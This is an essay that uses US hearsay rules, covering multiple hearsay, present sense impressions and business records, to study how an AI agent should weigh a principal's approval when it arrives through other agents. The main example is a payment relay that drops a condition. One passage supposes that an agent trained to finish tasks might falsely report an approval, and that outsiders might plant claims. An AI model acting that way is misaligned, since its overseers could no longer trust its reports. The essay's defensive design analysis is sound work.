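# Hearsay Rules in Evidence Law as a Model for Relayed Claims Between AI Agents

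## What hearsay is, and what a relayed claim between AI agents shares with it

Hearsay is a statement made outside a court proceeding and offered in that proceeding to prove that what it asserts is true. American federal courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, and lawyers have argued for about four centuries over when a court may rely on second-hand statements. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. Companies can run several agents together, and a similar problem now arises when one agent learns what a person wants only from another agent's report.

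Suppose Dana, a finance manager, tells her company's intake agent, "Pay the Ortega invoice once legal has signed off." The intake agent passes the request to a planning agent, which divides work into steps and assigns them. The planning agent then tells a payment agent, which can move money, "Dana has approved payment of the Ortega invoice."

Dana is a principal, meaning a party whose instructions an agent should act on. The message about her is a relayed claim, a report by one AI agent to another about what a principal said, wants or approved. The intake and planning agents are relaying agents, and the payment agent is the receiving agent, which must decide whether to act. Each step from one speaker to the next is a link. The condition about legal disappeared somewhere along the three links. The final message is not exactly false, since Dana did approve the payment in a sense, and a colleague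 might have summarized what she said the same way. But the payment agent cannot tell from that message alone whether legal has signed off, whether Dana ever mentioned legal, or whether she wrote anything at all.

### The definition in Rule 801

Rule 801(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in United States federal courts, defines hearsay. Under the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), a statement is hearsay if the person who made it (the declarant) did not make it while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and a party offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". A statement can be spoken, written or a gesture, such as pointing to a suspect in a line-up, but a person must have intended it as an assertion. On its face, this requirement excludes anything a machine produces. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule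 801 with effect from December 1, 2026, but the amendment concerns earlier statements by witnesses who do testify and leaves the definition unchanged.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, wrote the hearsay test as a logical rule for a computer to apply. The rule classifies a statement as hearsay only if it was made out of court, it contains an assertion, a party introduces it on a legal issue, and it is used to prove that assertion true. The last condition is the awkward one because it depends on why somebody wants the statement in evidence, so the same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another.

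*Some Suggestions for Defining and Classifying Hearsay* (Morgan, 1938) gives a plain case of hearsay. A witness, W, testifies that a man called B told her he had seen D commit some act. The lawyers can question W in court about whether B spoke those words, but she knows nothing about what D did. To make a finding about D, a court would have to rely on B's eyesight, memory, honesty and choice of words, so the real witness is B, who is not in court. Courts will not hear a witness who refuses the conditions they impose, and Morgan argued that a party should not get round those conditions "by the device of transmitting B's testimony through W".

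The drafting committee's notes to Rule 801 give an example of out-of-court statements that are not hearsay. General Motors had cancelled a dealer's franchise, and the dealer contended that the true reason was its refusal to finance sales through an affiliated finance company. General Motors replied with letters of complaint from the dealer's customers. The letters were offered to show why the company had acted, which they could explain even if every customer was mistaken. The same letters would have been hearsay if offered to prove that the dealer had treated its customers badly. The notes also exclude operative words, which do something by being said, such as granting permission.

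The Ortega message can also be used in two ways. When the payment agent relies on it as a reason to believe that Dana approved, that use meets every part of the hearsay definition except the requirement of a human speaker. An auditor who later asks why the payment agent released the money can use the same message whether or not it was accurate.

A harder case is one where the planning agent makes no claim about Dana. It might send only the instruction "Pay the Ortega invoice", from which the payment agent infers that somebody approved. Morgan discussed a human equivalent, in which an insurer pays out on a life policy and a party offers the payment as evidence that the insured man is dead. The insurer asserted nothing, but the inference depends on the insurer having got its facts right, and Morgan thought it sensible to treat such conduct like hearsay. The committee disagreed and kept conduct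 outside the definition unless the person meant to assert something, because people seldom fabricate by acting and the situation usually removes doubts about sincerity. That reasoning works well for an insurer, which parts with its own money, but is weaker for a planning agent, which has nothing of its own at stake when it issues an instruction.

### Four dangers and three safeguards

Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, explained why B's absence matters with a diagram that law teachers still use. The lower left corner of a triangle represents what the declarant said or did, the top represents what the declarant believed, and the lower right corner represents the fact that a party wants to prove. A court has to infer the belief from the words or conduct, and then the fact from the belief. The first inference can fail because the words are ambiguous and the listener misunderstands them,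 or because the declarant is insincere. The second can fail because the declarant misperceived the event or remembers it wrongly.

Tribe illustrated this with the 1971 nuclear test at Amchitka, Alaska. James Schlesinger, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. The trip doesn't prove that the test was safe. He was apparently trying to calm public fears, so he may not have believed it was safe himself. Even if he did, he could have forgotten some of the data or misread it.

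The list of dangers predates the triangle. The drafting committee, citing a 1948 article by Morgan among others, named perception, memory and narration, and treated sincerity as an aspect of those three. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Memorandum No. 19* breaks them into questions that a judge or juror could use: whether the witness's knowledge was accurate and full, whether the witness's present memory is "something constructed since the event", and whether the witness used words in their ordinary sense. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994, text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court listed all four dangers and attributed part of the danger in narration to the hearer, who may misunderstand the declarant's words or take them out of context.

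Witnesses in court also misremember and lie, but they are subject to three safeguards. They testify under oath, with a penalty for perjury, the judge or jury can observe their demeanour, and the opposing side can cross-examine them. The drafting committee thought the oath less effective than in earlier times, and it described the view that cross-examination exposes errors as a "belief, or perhaps hope". Even so, cross-examination is the most important safeguard in the modern account. Morgan noted that early English courts excluded hearsay because it was not sworn, but that in 1668 and 1696 courts rejected even sworn hearsay because the opponent had had no chance to cross-examine. He also observed that continental legal systems, which have nothing like Anglo-American cross-examination, do not reject hearsay, and he doubted that this was a coincidence.

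The treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh on November 17, 1603, illustrates the grievance behind the hearsay rule. The case against him rested almost entirely on the assertions of Lord Cobham, his alleged accomplice, who never testified. "Call my accuser before my face," Raleigh demanded, according to Suffolk University (2007), and the court refused. Cobham was in a cell nearby, according to *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015), and one of the Crown's reasons for not fetching him was that he "may for favour or fear retract" what he had said. The Crown's only live witness was a boat pilot named Dyer, who repeated what a Portuguese citizen had told him in Lisbon. The jury convicted Raleigh in under fifteen minutes.

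Lawyers often describe Raleigh's trial as the origin of the American right to confront one's accusers. The essay *Confrontation Stories* disputes that the right began in England, and according to Morgan, English courts did not settle on a general exclusion of hearsay until nearly a century after the trial. The trial is therefore better evidence of what people objected to than of where the rule came from.

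### Principals, operators and subagents

A court knows who its witnesses are and which side called them, but an AI agent may receive messages from several parties at once, with different claims on its obedience. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, wants them to sort these parties. Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are the companies and individuals who build products on the model. They usually instruct it through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. Users are those who then interact with the model.

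A party counts as an operator or a user because of its role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is, so an AI agent can be either. An agent that directs others, called an orchestrator, is an operator or user to those subagents, and they should give weight to its instructions. But the orchestrator should treat a subagent's output as information, even where it contains instructions. Claude need not do what agents working for someone else ask, such as software negotiating for the other side of a deal. Askell and colleagues describe all this as an aim that training may not achieve, and they expect to write more guidance for systems of many agents.

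In Dana's company, the business that set up the system is the operator and Dana is a user. The planning agent seems to be an orchestrator with the payment agent under it, though an engineer could have arranged the agents differently.

### The dangers in an AI relay

Sevier points out that the four dangers double when a witness repeats someone else's words, because each applies separately to the witness and the declarant. The Ortega message began with Dana and passed through two relaying agents. Dana's case can show only how agents might garble such messages, including some ways that don't resemble human errors. We would need measurements to know how often it happens.

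Ambiguity carries over to AI agents with the least change. The planning agent's sentence leaves out a condition, and the word "approved" hides the omission. In a finance department, that word can mean that the amount is right, that the budget holder has no objection, or that the money should go out today. The payment agent would also read the same sentence if the planning agent had checked with legal, found the sign-off and reported its conclusion. The payment would then be proper, but the message would credit Dana with a conclusion that the planning agent drew.

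Memory works differently for humans and language models. Human witnesses forget gradually and fill the gaps without noticing. A language model works from its context, the text available to it at a given moment, and Dana's sentence does not fade from that text over time. But contexts have a size limit, and in a long task the system may replace older material with a summary. If the planning agent's summary contains only "Ortega invoice: Dana OK", the condition is lost all at once, with no sign that it ever existed. The Supreme Court's worry about words taken out of context applies here almost literally. If the intake agent stored the original message, however, someone can still look up Dana's exact words, which nobody can do with B's recollection of D.

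Most of the usual causes of misperception are absent here. The intake agent received the characters Dana typed, so distance and bad light play no part, although a voice system would bring mishearing back. But an agent may receive the last email in a thread without the earlier one in which Dana set her condition. It may also attribute to Dana a line that someone else wrote in a document attached to the invoice. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not commands, but that protects the payment agent only if the agents before it kept track of where each line came from.

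Of the hearsay dangers, insincerity is the hardest to match in AI agents. Raleigh argued that Cobham had lied to clear his own name, and a jury can weigh a motive like that. An AI agent may, with no motive at all, report an approval that nobody gave. Sadowski and Chudziak, citing other research, note that hallucination, in which a model generates plausible but incorrect output, persists even in state-of-the-art models. An approval invented this way would mislead as a lie does, and a receiving agent would be wrong to feel reassured because it found no motive to deceive. Something closer to deceit could also occur if an outsider planted the claim, or if training that rewards finished tasks pushed an agent towards reporting whatever approval lets it finish.

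These differences put some strain on the triangle, because it runs through the declarant's beliefs, and it is far from clear that a planning agent has beliefs in the sense Tribe needed. In a footnote, he anticipated a related objection, that an "uncompromising behaviorist" might ignore the mind and ask only how often the fact is present when the words are. Tribe doubted that this view was coherent for people, but noted that even a behaviorist would want to know about a declarant's use of language, tendency to lie and eyesight, since these affect how reliably the words match the fact. For a relaying agent, the behaviorist's approach may well be the more natural one. We would ask how often the principal gave an approval when the agent reported one, and how often that approval came without conditions.

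Courtroom safeguards work unevenly for AI agents. An oath does little to bind an agent that can't be prosecuted for perjury, and a one-line message has no demeanour to observe. The payment agent can still ask the planning agent whether Dana attached any conditions. But the planning agent will answer from the same compressed context that produced the message, so it may report in good faith that there were none, even if Dana set some. The question has to reach a link in the chain that still has Dana's original words.

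### Truth and authority

The payment agent also has to decide whether what was reported gives it authority to act, which is a separate question from whether the report is true. Suppose the agent obtains Dana's original message and knows exactly what she wrote. It still has to work out whether legal has signed off, and whether a finance manager at this company may approve an invoice of this size. Or suppose Dana may approve anything she likes. The agent still has to find out whether she approved this invoice.

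Courts usually face these questions separately. A jury that hears what B saw has to decide what happened, but B's words don't instruct the jury to do anything. The payment agent faces both questions at once, because the sentence it receives both reports a past event and works as a go-ahead. The sentence's authority can also change while its truth stays the same. Under *Claude's Constitution*, an instruction to pay carries weight if the planning agent is the payment agent's orchestrator, but the same words are only information if the planning agent is the payment agent's subagent.

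Askell and colleagues also write that Claude should be wary of giving more than a user's level of trust to an unverified message in the user's part of a conversation that is supposedly from the operator. Claude can be less wary if the message asks for more caution, because Claude would agree to that even if a user asked. If the planning agent had written that Dana wanted the Ortega payment held until Monday, the payment agent could probably have held it without first checking that she said so.

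## The case for excluding second-hand claims unless every link qualifies

A company could forbid its payment agent to rely on a report of what Dana said unless every link in the chain meets a standard the company set in advance. American courts treat hearsay in roughly this way. Defenders of the courts' approach point out that a recipient has no good way to test an absent speaker, and so can't reliably tell sound reports from unsound ones.

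### Cross-examination, predictability and the original source

John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar who published a famous treatise on evidence in 1904, put the argument most confidently. As quoted in Stryker's *Cross-Examination* (1952), he described a conviction, growing over two centuries, that courts should not use any statement as testimony until cross-examination has probed it, unless a special exception applies. He called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He conceded that a skilled lawyer can use it to make truth look like falsehood, but he thought proper control could remedy the abuse.

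The first item on the trial lawyer Stryker's list of a cross-examiner's aims was to make the witness modify an assertion. If the payment agent could ask Dana "Did you attach any conditions?", her answer would turn a plain approval into a conditional one. Stryker also quotes the English judge James Fitzjames Stephen on French trials, where the parties had to put their questions through the presiding judge. Stephen compared this to fighting by "telling a proxy where to strike". A payment agent that can reach Dana only through two other agents has much the same problem, and those agents may garble her reply as well as her original message.

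In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), reproduced by the West Virginia Judiciary (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let courts judge an important class of untested statements by other signs of reliability, such as their detail or the speaker's motives. Prosecutors had used Sylvia Crawford's statement to the police against her husband, who was on trial for a stabbing and could not cross-examine her. The trial judge listed reasons to think the statement reliable, an appeals court listed reasons to think it wasn't, and the state's highest court then relied only on how well it matched the husband's own account. One of the trial judge's reasons was that she had seen the events herself, but she had told the police that she shut her eyes during part of the fight.

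The opinion in *Crawford* also cites cases in which courts found statements reliable for opposite reasons. One court trusted a statement because its accusation was "detailed", and another because the accusation was "fleeting". One court counted the speaker's being in custody as a sign of reliability, while another relied on the speaker's not being in custody. The Colorado Supreme Court found one statement more reliable because it came immediately after the events, and another because two years had passed. The U.S. Supreme Court warned that "vague standards are manipulable" and insisted on cross-examination instead of a judge's opinion about reliability.

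*Crawford* concerns a criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses, and the Court left the states free to handle other hearsay flexibly, so the case doesn't settle what the hearsay rule should be. But the committee that drafted the federal rules had similar worries about weighing each statement on its merits. In its notes, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints with the rules, the committee granted that others had "impressively advocated" this method. It rejected the method because it would give judges too much discretion, make rulings harder to predict, and require more preparation for trial.

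The worry about manipulation seems even stronger for a payment agent. Someone who wants a fraudulent payment may be able to write the message the agent evaluates, and can include an invoice number, a time of day and a reassuring mention of the legal team. These details cannot satisfy a rule that requires Dana's original message from a system the forger cannot alter, however convincing they are.

Categories can be vague too. *Crawford v. Washington: What Would Justice Thomas Do?*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues that the Court's new test is no more predictable than the one it replaced. Under the new test, courts decide whether a statement is "testimonial", a word the Court declined to define fully. A rule for agents can avoid some of this vagueness by using categories that a program can apply, for example by checking whether the intake system holds a message from Dana about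 this invoice.

A firm rule also gives people a reason to produce the original source. According to *Best evidence rule*, English and American courts once required the best evidence that the nature of a case allowed, and this was a traditional justification for rejecting hearsay, though the requirement has long since lapsed. Nance (1988) argued in *Best Evidence Principle* that evidence law still contains the underlying principle that a party should present the best evidence reasonably available. In Dana's company, the engineers who built the planning agent have little reason to make it attach her message if the payment agent accepts summaries, but if it refuses them, payments stop until the engineers make that change.

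The drafting committee noted that parties would still have some incentive to call live witnesses without a hearsay rule, because a live witness impresses a court more than a second-hand report. That incentive disappears in an automated system once a summary is enough to release a payment.

### How Rules 802 and 805 work together

Rule 802 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes hearsay inadmissible unless a federal statute, the rules themselves or another rule prescribed by the Supreme Court provides otherwise. The same default applies to multiple hearsay, a statement that passed through two or more speakers before reaching the court. Rule 805, *Hearsay Within Hearsay*, allows a court to admit it if "each part of the combined statements conforms with an exception to the rule".

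Each link can qualify under a different exception. The explanatory note to the North Dakota Rules of Evidence's *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay* (2014) gives the example of a dying person's statement that repeats what somebody else said while watching an event. A link can also qualify because it is not hearsay, according to the advisory commission's comments on *Rule 805* of the Tennessee Rules of Evidence.

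The federal committee illustrated the rule with a hospital record that a party offers to prove a patient's age. The claim has two links, because the patient's wife supplied the age and someone at the hospital wrote it down.

The court has the written entry in front of it, so the entry comes first. The exception for business records covers it because hospital staff make such entries as a regular part of their work. But the exception does not cover the wife's statement, because she was not acting in the routine of the business when she gave the information. On its own, the entry can prove only that she gave a certain age. Tennessee's commission applies the same limit to a nurse's note of a patient's words, which is admissible "to the extent of showing what words were spoken".

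The wife's statement therefore needs its own exception, and the committee found two that could apply. It could count as a statement of family history, if she is unavailable to testify, or as a statement made for diagnosis or treatment. Since both links then qualify, the court can admit the record as proof of the patient's age.

Suppose the wife had also said, a day after the accident that injured him, that the other driver ran a red light, and the same employee had written that down. The entry would be just as routine, but the colour of the light has no bearing on treatment. Her statement would therefore ordinarily fit no exception, and the court would exclude that line while admitting the one above it.

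Hawaii has an identical rule. According to the official commentary on the Hawaii Rules of Evidence's *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay* (1980), if each level qualifies independently, the guarantee of trustworthiness is "as great as for single-level hearsay". This is hard to accept as a statement about error rates, because the wife may misremember the age and the employee may then mistype it, which adds a source of error that her own statement didn't have. The claim makes more sense if it means that each speaker has met the standard the law would demand of a single speaker. The federal committee wrote more cautiously that each link "falls under sufficient assurances". The difference matters little for a hospital record with two links, but it matters more for a group of agents that can pass a message along ten times in a minute, because the chance of an error somewhere could keep growing even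 if every link qualified.

Admitting the record also does not require anyone to believe it. A jury that hears the patient's age can still decide the hospital got it wrong.

### Where the Dana chain fails

Some engineers already know of Rule 805. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), a proposal for tracking where each claim in a system of agents came from, cites it. We can examine the Ortega payment as the committee examined the hospital record if we leave aside the requirement of a human speaker.

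Dana told the intake agent, "Pay the Ortega invoice once legal has signed off." Those are operative words, because saying them gave the agent permission. They are not hearsay when the question is what she permitted, so this link passes, but only for permission to pay after legal has signed off.

The intake agent then reported her request to the planning agent. That report is useful only if it is true, so it needs a hearsay exception. The business records exception is the natural candidate if the intake agent stores every user's message word for word and forwards the stored text. A new paraphrase written each time is much less like a routine record.

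The planning agent's message, "Dana has approved payment of the Ortega invoice," fits no hearsay exception. The planning agent received no words from Dana directly, so it was not describing an event as it observed it. It also wrote the sentence to complete one task, not to keep a routine record. Courts treat a company's own statements differently when an opponent offers them against the company in a lawsuit, but the payment agent is not an opponent in a lawsuit. The chain fails at this link even if the previous link has a perfect log, because Rule 805 requires each link to qualify on its own.

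The payment agent has lost one piece of evidence that Dana agreed, but it should not conclude from this that she refused. The obvious remedy is to skip the planning agent's summary and fetch the stored message from the intake system. The chain then consists of Dana's words and a routine copy of them, and the payment agent can see the condition about legal that was missing from the summary.

That outcome makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. If the planning agent had written "Dana has approved payment of the Ortega invoice, subject to legal," the same test would have rejected an accurate report. Rule 805 sorts statements by how they came about, so the payment agent would have had to check the log in either case.

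### Too many exceptions and too much lost evidence

Critics have long doubted that the hearsay rule excludes the right things. Rule 803 alone has 23 exceptions that apply whether or not the declarant could testify. The drafting committee recorded the complaint that the scheme is "bulky and complex" and does not realistically separate good hearsay from bad. *The Mystery of the Available Declarant* summarizes a related criticism by the legal scholar Eleanor Swift, that the categories are both overinclusive and underinclusive. The committee also added a catch-all for statements with "comparable circumstantial guarantees of trustworthiness", which brings back much of the weighing that the committee had rejected.

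Defenders can answer that most of the exceptions at least exist before the dispute begins, so a judge cannot invent one to suit the case. A company could also manage with fewer exceptions than courts have. Courts accumulated theirs over centuries of dealing with whatever people happened to say or write, but a company designs the messages its agents send, so it could recognize only one or two kinds of record and require the agents to produce them.

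Lost evidence is a more serious objection, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mima Queen and child, Petitioners for Freedom, v. Hepburn* (1813) shows. Mima Queen and her child claimed their freedom through an ancestor, Mary Queen, who had arrived in America about a century earlier. One witness could repeat what his mother said she had often heard from her father. The Queens' lawyer, F. S. Key, argued that if courts refused such evidence, "it will be impossible to prove any ancient fact". Opposing counsel replied that hearsay of hearsay is like a copy of a copy.

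Chief Justice Marshall ruled against the family. He reasoned that hearsay implies that better testimony exists, that it is intrinsically weak, and that people could use it to commit fraud. He would not make an exception when the eyewitnesses had died, because then "no man could feel safe in any property". The ruling therefore demanded first-hand proof from people who had no way to provide it. Justice Duvall dissented, writing that Maryland's courts had accepted hearsay in old freedom claims and that the new ruling "cuts up by the roots all claims of the kind".

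Modern defenders do not go that far. The drafting committee thought it "clear folly" to do without evidence whenever the best evidence is missing, and treated the exceptions as a sensible compromise. The payment agent is in a much better position than Mima Queen was, since Dana is alive and works for the same company. Excluding the summary will usually cause only a short delay. This argument is weaker when Dana is on a long flight and a supplier will cut off deliveries at midnight, or when the company's agents handle thousands of small approvals a day and she would have to confirm each one.

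### One reader instead of a judge and a jury

In an American jury trial, the judge rules on a disputed statement, and if the judge excludes it, the jury ideally never learns what it was. A receiving agent normally does both the judge's job and the jury's. It has to read "Dana has approved" to recognize a relayed claim, so the words are already in its context before it can decide whether to exclude them.

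Telling the agent to disregard these claims may not be enough. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 short texts that gave a fact, such as the day of a meeting, and then corrected it. In eight of nine models, the overridden value still pulled later predictions towards itself by 0.6 to 2.3 nats (a logarithmic unit), or factors of about 1.8 to 10. The ninth model's predictions moved away from that value.

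The researchers then blocked parts of each model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. In six models, the overridden statement still influenced the answer when they stopped only the answer from drawing on it. The influence disappeared when they stopped all the later text from drawing on the statement, which is almost the same as never showing it to the model. The largest models had about 70 billion parameters, and a corrected meeting day differs from an unverified approval, so leading models might do better with Dana's case. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on telling an agent to ignore what it has just read.

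Judges who sit without a jury have the same difficulty, because they decide the facts after reading the statements they exclude. Appeal courts generally presume that judges disregard those statements. Koch (2018) writes in *The Hearsay Rule's True Raison d'Etre* that Wigmore believed the rule developed because jurors overvalue statements that nobody has cross-examined, and that judges' training and experience protect them from this mistake. If he was right, the rule's best-known defender gives an AI agent a reason to follow it only if the agent overvalues such statements as jurors do.

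Koch disputes this history. England's courts of equity, where judges decided the facts without a jury, also excluded hearsay. Wigmore thought they had copied the rule from the common law courts. Koch argues from case reports and treatises, mostly from 1550 to 1750, that seven separate rules merged into the hearsay rule. Two of these, he argues, seem to have developed first in equity, which copying could not explain. In his account, judges thought that they, like jurors, needed to observe witnesses and hear them cross-examined.

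Koch's argument gives a single reader a reason to want a hearsay rule, but it does not show that the reader can forget an excluded statement. Bench trials partly address this problem by usually requiring judges to state their findings, so that an appeal court can check whether admissible evidence supports them. Similarly, a company could require its payment agent to cite a stored message for every payment and have a separate program check that the message exists.

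A filter outside the model comes closer to restoring the division between judge and jury. *PCM* (2026) proposes such a system and gives the example of one agent asking another to refund $120 on an order. A digital signature would prove who sent the request, but the sender is the one whose claims are in doubt. The proposal therefore routes agents' tool calls through a signing service that the agents cannot control, so that a claim can rest on a record written by someone other than the agent making it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related design that signs the request at every hop and checks the authority behind it separately from the sender's identity.

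Such filters still have to interpret what they find. *PCM* places the difficulty in the step from a record to a claim. A signed record can prove that Dana wrote "once legal has signed off", but some person or program has to decide whether those words allow a payment today. Deleting unsupported claims before the model sees them is also difficult, because if a filter removes "Dana has approved" and leaves "Pay the Ortega invoice", the payment agent may infer the approval anyway.

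Putting the check on the payment is probably safer than putting it on the relayed message. The payment system could refuse to release money without a stored message from Dana and a record of legal's sign-off, whatever the payment agent has read or inferred. But the company would have to list in advance every action that needs such a check, and an agent could still act on a bad summary when the action is not on the list.

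## Why courts accept present sense impressions and business records, and whether the reasons hold for AI agents

American courts have long admitted some second-hand statements without hearing from the people who made them. Two of the exceptions in Rule 803 cover statements similar to those AI agents send and store. A present sense impression is a remark about an event made while it is happening, and a business record is an entry an organization makes routinely. Courts accept both because of beliefs about how people behave. A company that copied these exceptions without checking whether those beliefs hold for AI agents might let a payment system act on an unreliable message or record only because it looks like something a court would admit.

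### Little time to forget and little time to invent

Rule 803(1) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* covers a statement that describes or explains an event or condition, made while the speaker was perceiving it or immediately afterwards. In *United States v. Darnell Boyce*, Judge Williams (2014) wrote that her court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, requires the speaker to have perceived the event personally, described it "without calculated narration", and spoken during the event or just after it.

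According to the advisory committee's notes to Federal Rule of Evidence 803, someone who describes an event almost as it happens is unlikely to misrepresent it deliberately. The speaker has also had little time to forget it. The exception for present sense impressions therefore addresses two of the four hearsay dangers, insincerity and faulty memory. It does little about ambiguous wording or misperception, since people can misjudge a car's speed even while watching it.

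According to the treatise chapter *§ 33.04 Present Sense Impressions*, courts originally also accepted present sense impressions because the listener could see whether the statement was right. Rule 803(1) does not require this, and an emergency operator who hears about a fight by telephone usually can't see it.

In *Boyce*, Sarah Portis told a 911 operator on the evening of March 27, 2010, that the father of her child had just hit her. The operator asked about weapons, and she mentioned a gun. When the operator pressed her, she said "I think so", then "Yes!". The operator warned her that she could go to jail for lying, and she said she was positive. The police chased Darnell Boyce, and an officer saw him throw a gun over a garage. Boyce later wrote to Portis from jail, giving her the wording for a retraction. She did not testify at his trial, so the prosecution played the recorded call for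 the jury.

The trial judge admitted the recording both as a present sense impression and as an excited utterance, a statement made under the stress of a startling event. The appeals court upheld the second ground and did not decide the first. Portis had run upstairs to a neighbour before calling, and she mentioned the gun only in answer to a question, which made it somewhat more likely that she had calculated what to say.

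Judge Richard Posner, in *United States v. Darnell Boyce*, agreed with the outcome but attacked both exceptions. "I don't get it," he wrote of the theory that immediacy keeps people honest. Courts had stretched "immediately" to 10, 16 and even 23 minutes, and he cited a finding that a person can make up a lie in less than one second. In his example, an acquaintance asks whether his new dog is beautiful, and Posner immediately says yes, though he thinks the dog is hideous. He also quoted Wigmore, who in 1904 had called this way of admitting hearsay "an arbitrary and unreasoned test". Posner wanted a simpler rule that would admit hearsay when it is reliable and useful, not one that would admit less of it.

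His argument that most lies are spontaneous, which cites a study in which planned lies were rarer, is weaker than it looks. People say most things without planning them, so most lies could be spontaneous even if immediate statements were very reliable. A better test would compare the share of immediate statements that are false with the share of later ones. The one-second finding is a stronger objection, because the exception rests on the idea that lying takes more time than the speaker has.

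The committee responsible for the evidence rules put Posner's criticism on its agenda (U.S. Courts, 2014) and later received a survey of the psychology. Lau (2016), in *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions*, found no study that had tested the exception directly. The nearest research is on when people lie and how much effort lying takes. In one common experiment, people roll a die under a cup and earn money based on the number they report. Researchers who compared such studies with ones that offer no reward suggested that people tell the truth by default when they have no reason to lie, and lying takes effort, but that when a lie would obviously pay, their first response may be to lie, and honesty takes effort.

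Once a speaker has decided to lie, composing the lie generally takes more effort than telling the truth, especially if it has to fit into a story. Leaving something out takes less effort than making something up. Lau concluded that time pressure may well reduce lying, although the research is inconclusive. Time pressure helps less if the speaker could quickly see an advantage in lying. It should help more in Portis's case, because the pressure on her to change her story seems to have come after the call.

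### Immediate reports from an AI agent

Suppose the intake agent reports to the planning agent one second after Dana presses enter. The report meets the timing condition, and the intake agent received her words directly. The planning agent's later message about Dana fails the personal perception condition, no matter how quickly the planning agent writes it.

Speed does protect against one kind of loss, because an intake agent that reports before the system compresses its context can still read Dana's condition about legal. But elapsed time is the wrong measure of that risk. An agent can hold the full message in its context for 23 minutes and lose nothing, or lose the condition in four seconds if a summary replaces the message. A company would do better to count the summaries and paraphrases between Dana's words and the report. An exact copy that an agent fetches from storage a week later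 would usually be safer than a paraphrase it wrote immediately.

The other half of the rationale fails for language models. Lau partly defends the exception, mainly because a liar has to do the extra work of holding back the truth and inventing something to replace it. A language model that hallucinates an approval generates the false sentence the same way as a true one, one token at a time, so there is no reason to expect an unintended error to take longer. Lau considered the nearest human equivalent, confabulation, in which people report false memories without knowing they are false. He thought it little threat to the exception because it mostly follows brain damage, memory tests, or long and pressured questioning, but the equivalent error may be the main threat with language models.

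Lau also pointed out that a person who makes a present sense impression has chosen to speak when the easiest way to deceive would have been to say nothing. This gives the payment agent little reason to trust the planning agent's message, because the planning agent did send one but left information out of it.

The older reason, that the listener could check the statement, carries over best to AI agents, although the modern rule no longer requires it. The 911 operator could not look into Portis's apartment, but a payment agent with access to the intake system can open the message that the planning agent describes. It then hardly needs the exception, because it no longer relies on the planning agent's description.

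### Routine, duty and reliance

Rule 803(6) admits a record of an act, event, condition, opinion or diagnosis on five conditions:

- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
- An organization kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
- Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
- A custodian or another qualified witness shows all of this, in testimony or by a certificate.
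- The opponent does not show that the source, the method or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

The 2013 wording of the last condition did not specify who had to show a problem. The current wording requires the opponent to show one, so a party with a routine record starts with an advantage.

The business records exception began as a concession to shopkeepers. Judge Hubbs (1930) recounts in *Johnson v. Lutz* that until 1815 New York shopkeepers could not use their own books to prove what a customer owed. After that they could, but only if they had dealt regularly with the customer, kept honest books, proved that they had delivered some of the goods, and employed no clerk. A century later, businesses had so many clerks that calling each one as a witness was expensive and often impossible. A committee under Morgan proposed a broader rule in 1927. New York enacted it in 1928, and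 Congress followed in 1936.

The notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence give several explanations for why business records are usually accurate: businesses check them systematically, making regular entries builds habits of precision, businesses act on the entries and learn from experience whether they can rely on them, and employees have a duty to be accurate as part of a continuing job. Wigmore, whom Hubbs quotes, gave most weight to reliance. He argued that because merchants stake their own money on such books, courts should "cease to be pedantic and endeavor to be practical".

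Relying on records exposes some errors more readily than others. A supplier is more likely to complain about being underpaid than overpaid. If the payment agent pays the Ortega invoice before legal has signed off, Ortega has no reason to object, and the company may not notice for months. Reliance would therefore improve a company's records of amounts owed sooner than its records of who approved what.

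### Informants outside the business

*Johnson v. Lutz* set an important limit on the business records exception. John Johnson died when his motorcycle collided with a truck, and the defense offered a policeman's report of the accident. The policeman arrived afterwards and wrote down what bystanders told him. The record did not show whether they had seen the collision or were repeating what someone else had said. New York's highest court held that the trial judge had rightly excluded the report. The statute covered records made by people with a duty to make them, using information from people with a duty to supply it, and the bystanders had no such duty.

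The committee adopted the same limit for the federal rule, which is why the hospital's entry could not by itself prove the age that the patient's wife gave. Wigmore disagreed with the New York decision, but most courts followed it. New York courts still applied the same limit 85 years later, according to a summary in the New York Appellate Digest (2015), treating an accident report as a business record if the officer personally observed the facts or the informant had a business duty to relate them.

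This limit suits AI agents well, because an agent's log can mix statements from insiders and outsiders. Dana is an insider with a duty, since she approves invoices as part of her job. But suppose the Ortega invoice arrives with the line "Approved by Dana, finance", and the intake agent copies that line exactly into its log. The log would then prove that the invoice contained the line, but the only source for the approval would be Ortega, who has no duty to Dana's company and wants the money. If the log records only "Dana approved", nobody can tell whether the statement came from an insider or an outsider. A log would therefore have to name the source of each statement before the exception could sensibly apply.

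It is less clear whether the agents themselves have a duty in the relevant sense. An employee who falsifies the books can lose their job, and an employer can explain why accuracy matters. Engineers can instruct an agent to be accurate and train it to comply, but they would need to measure whether that worked. A receiving agent can infer little about the error rate from the word "duty."

### Records made with a dispute in view

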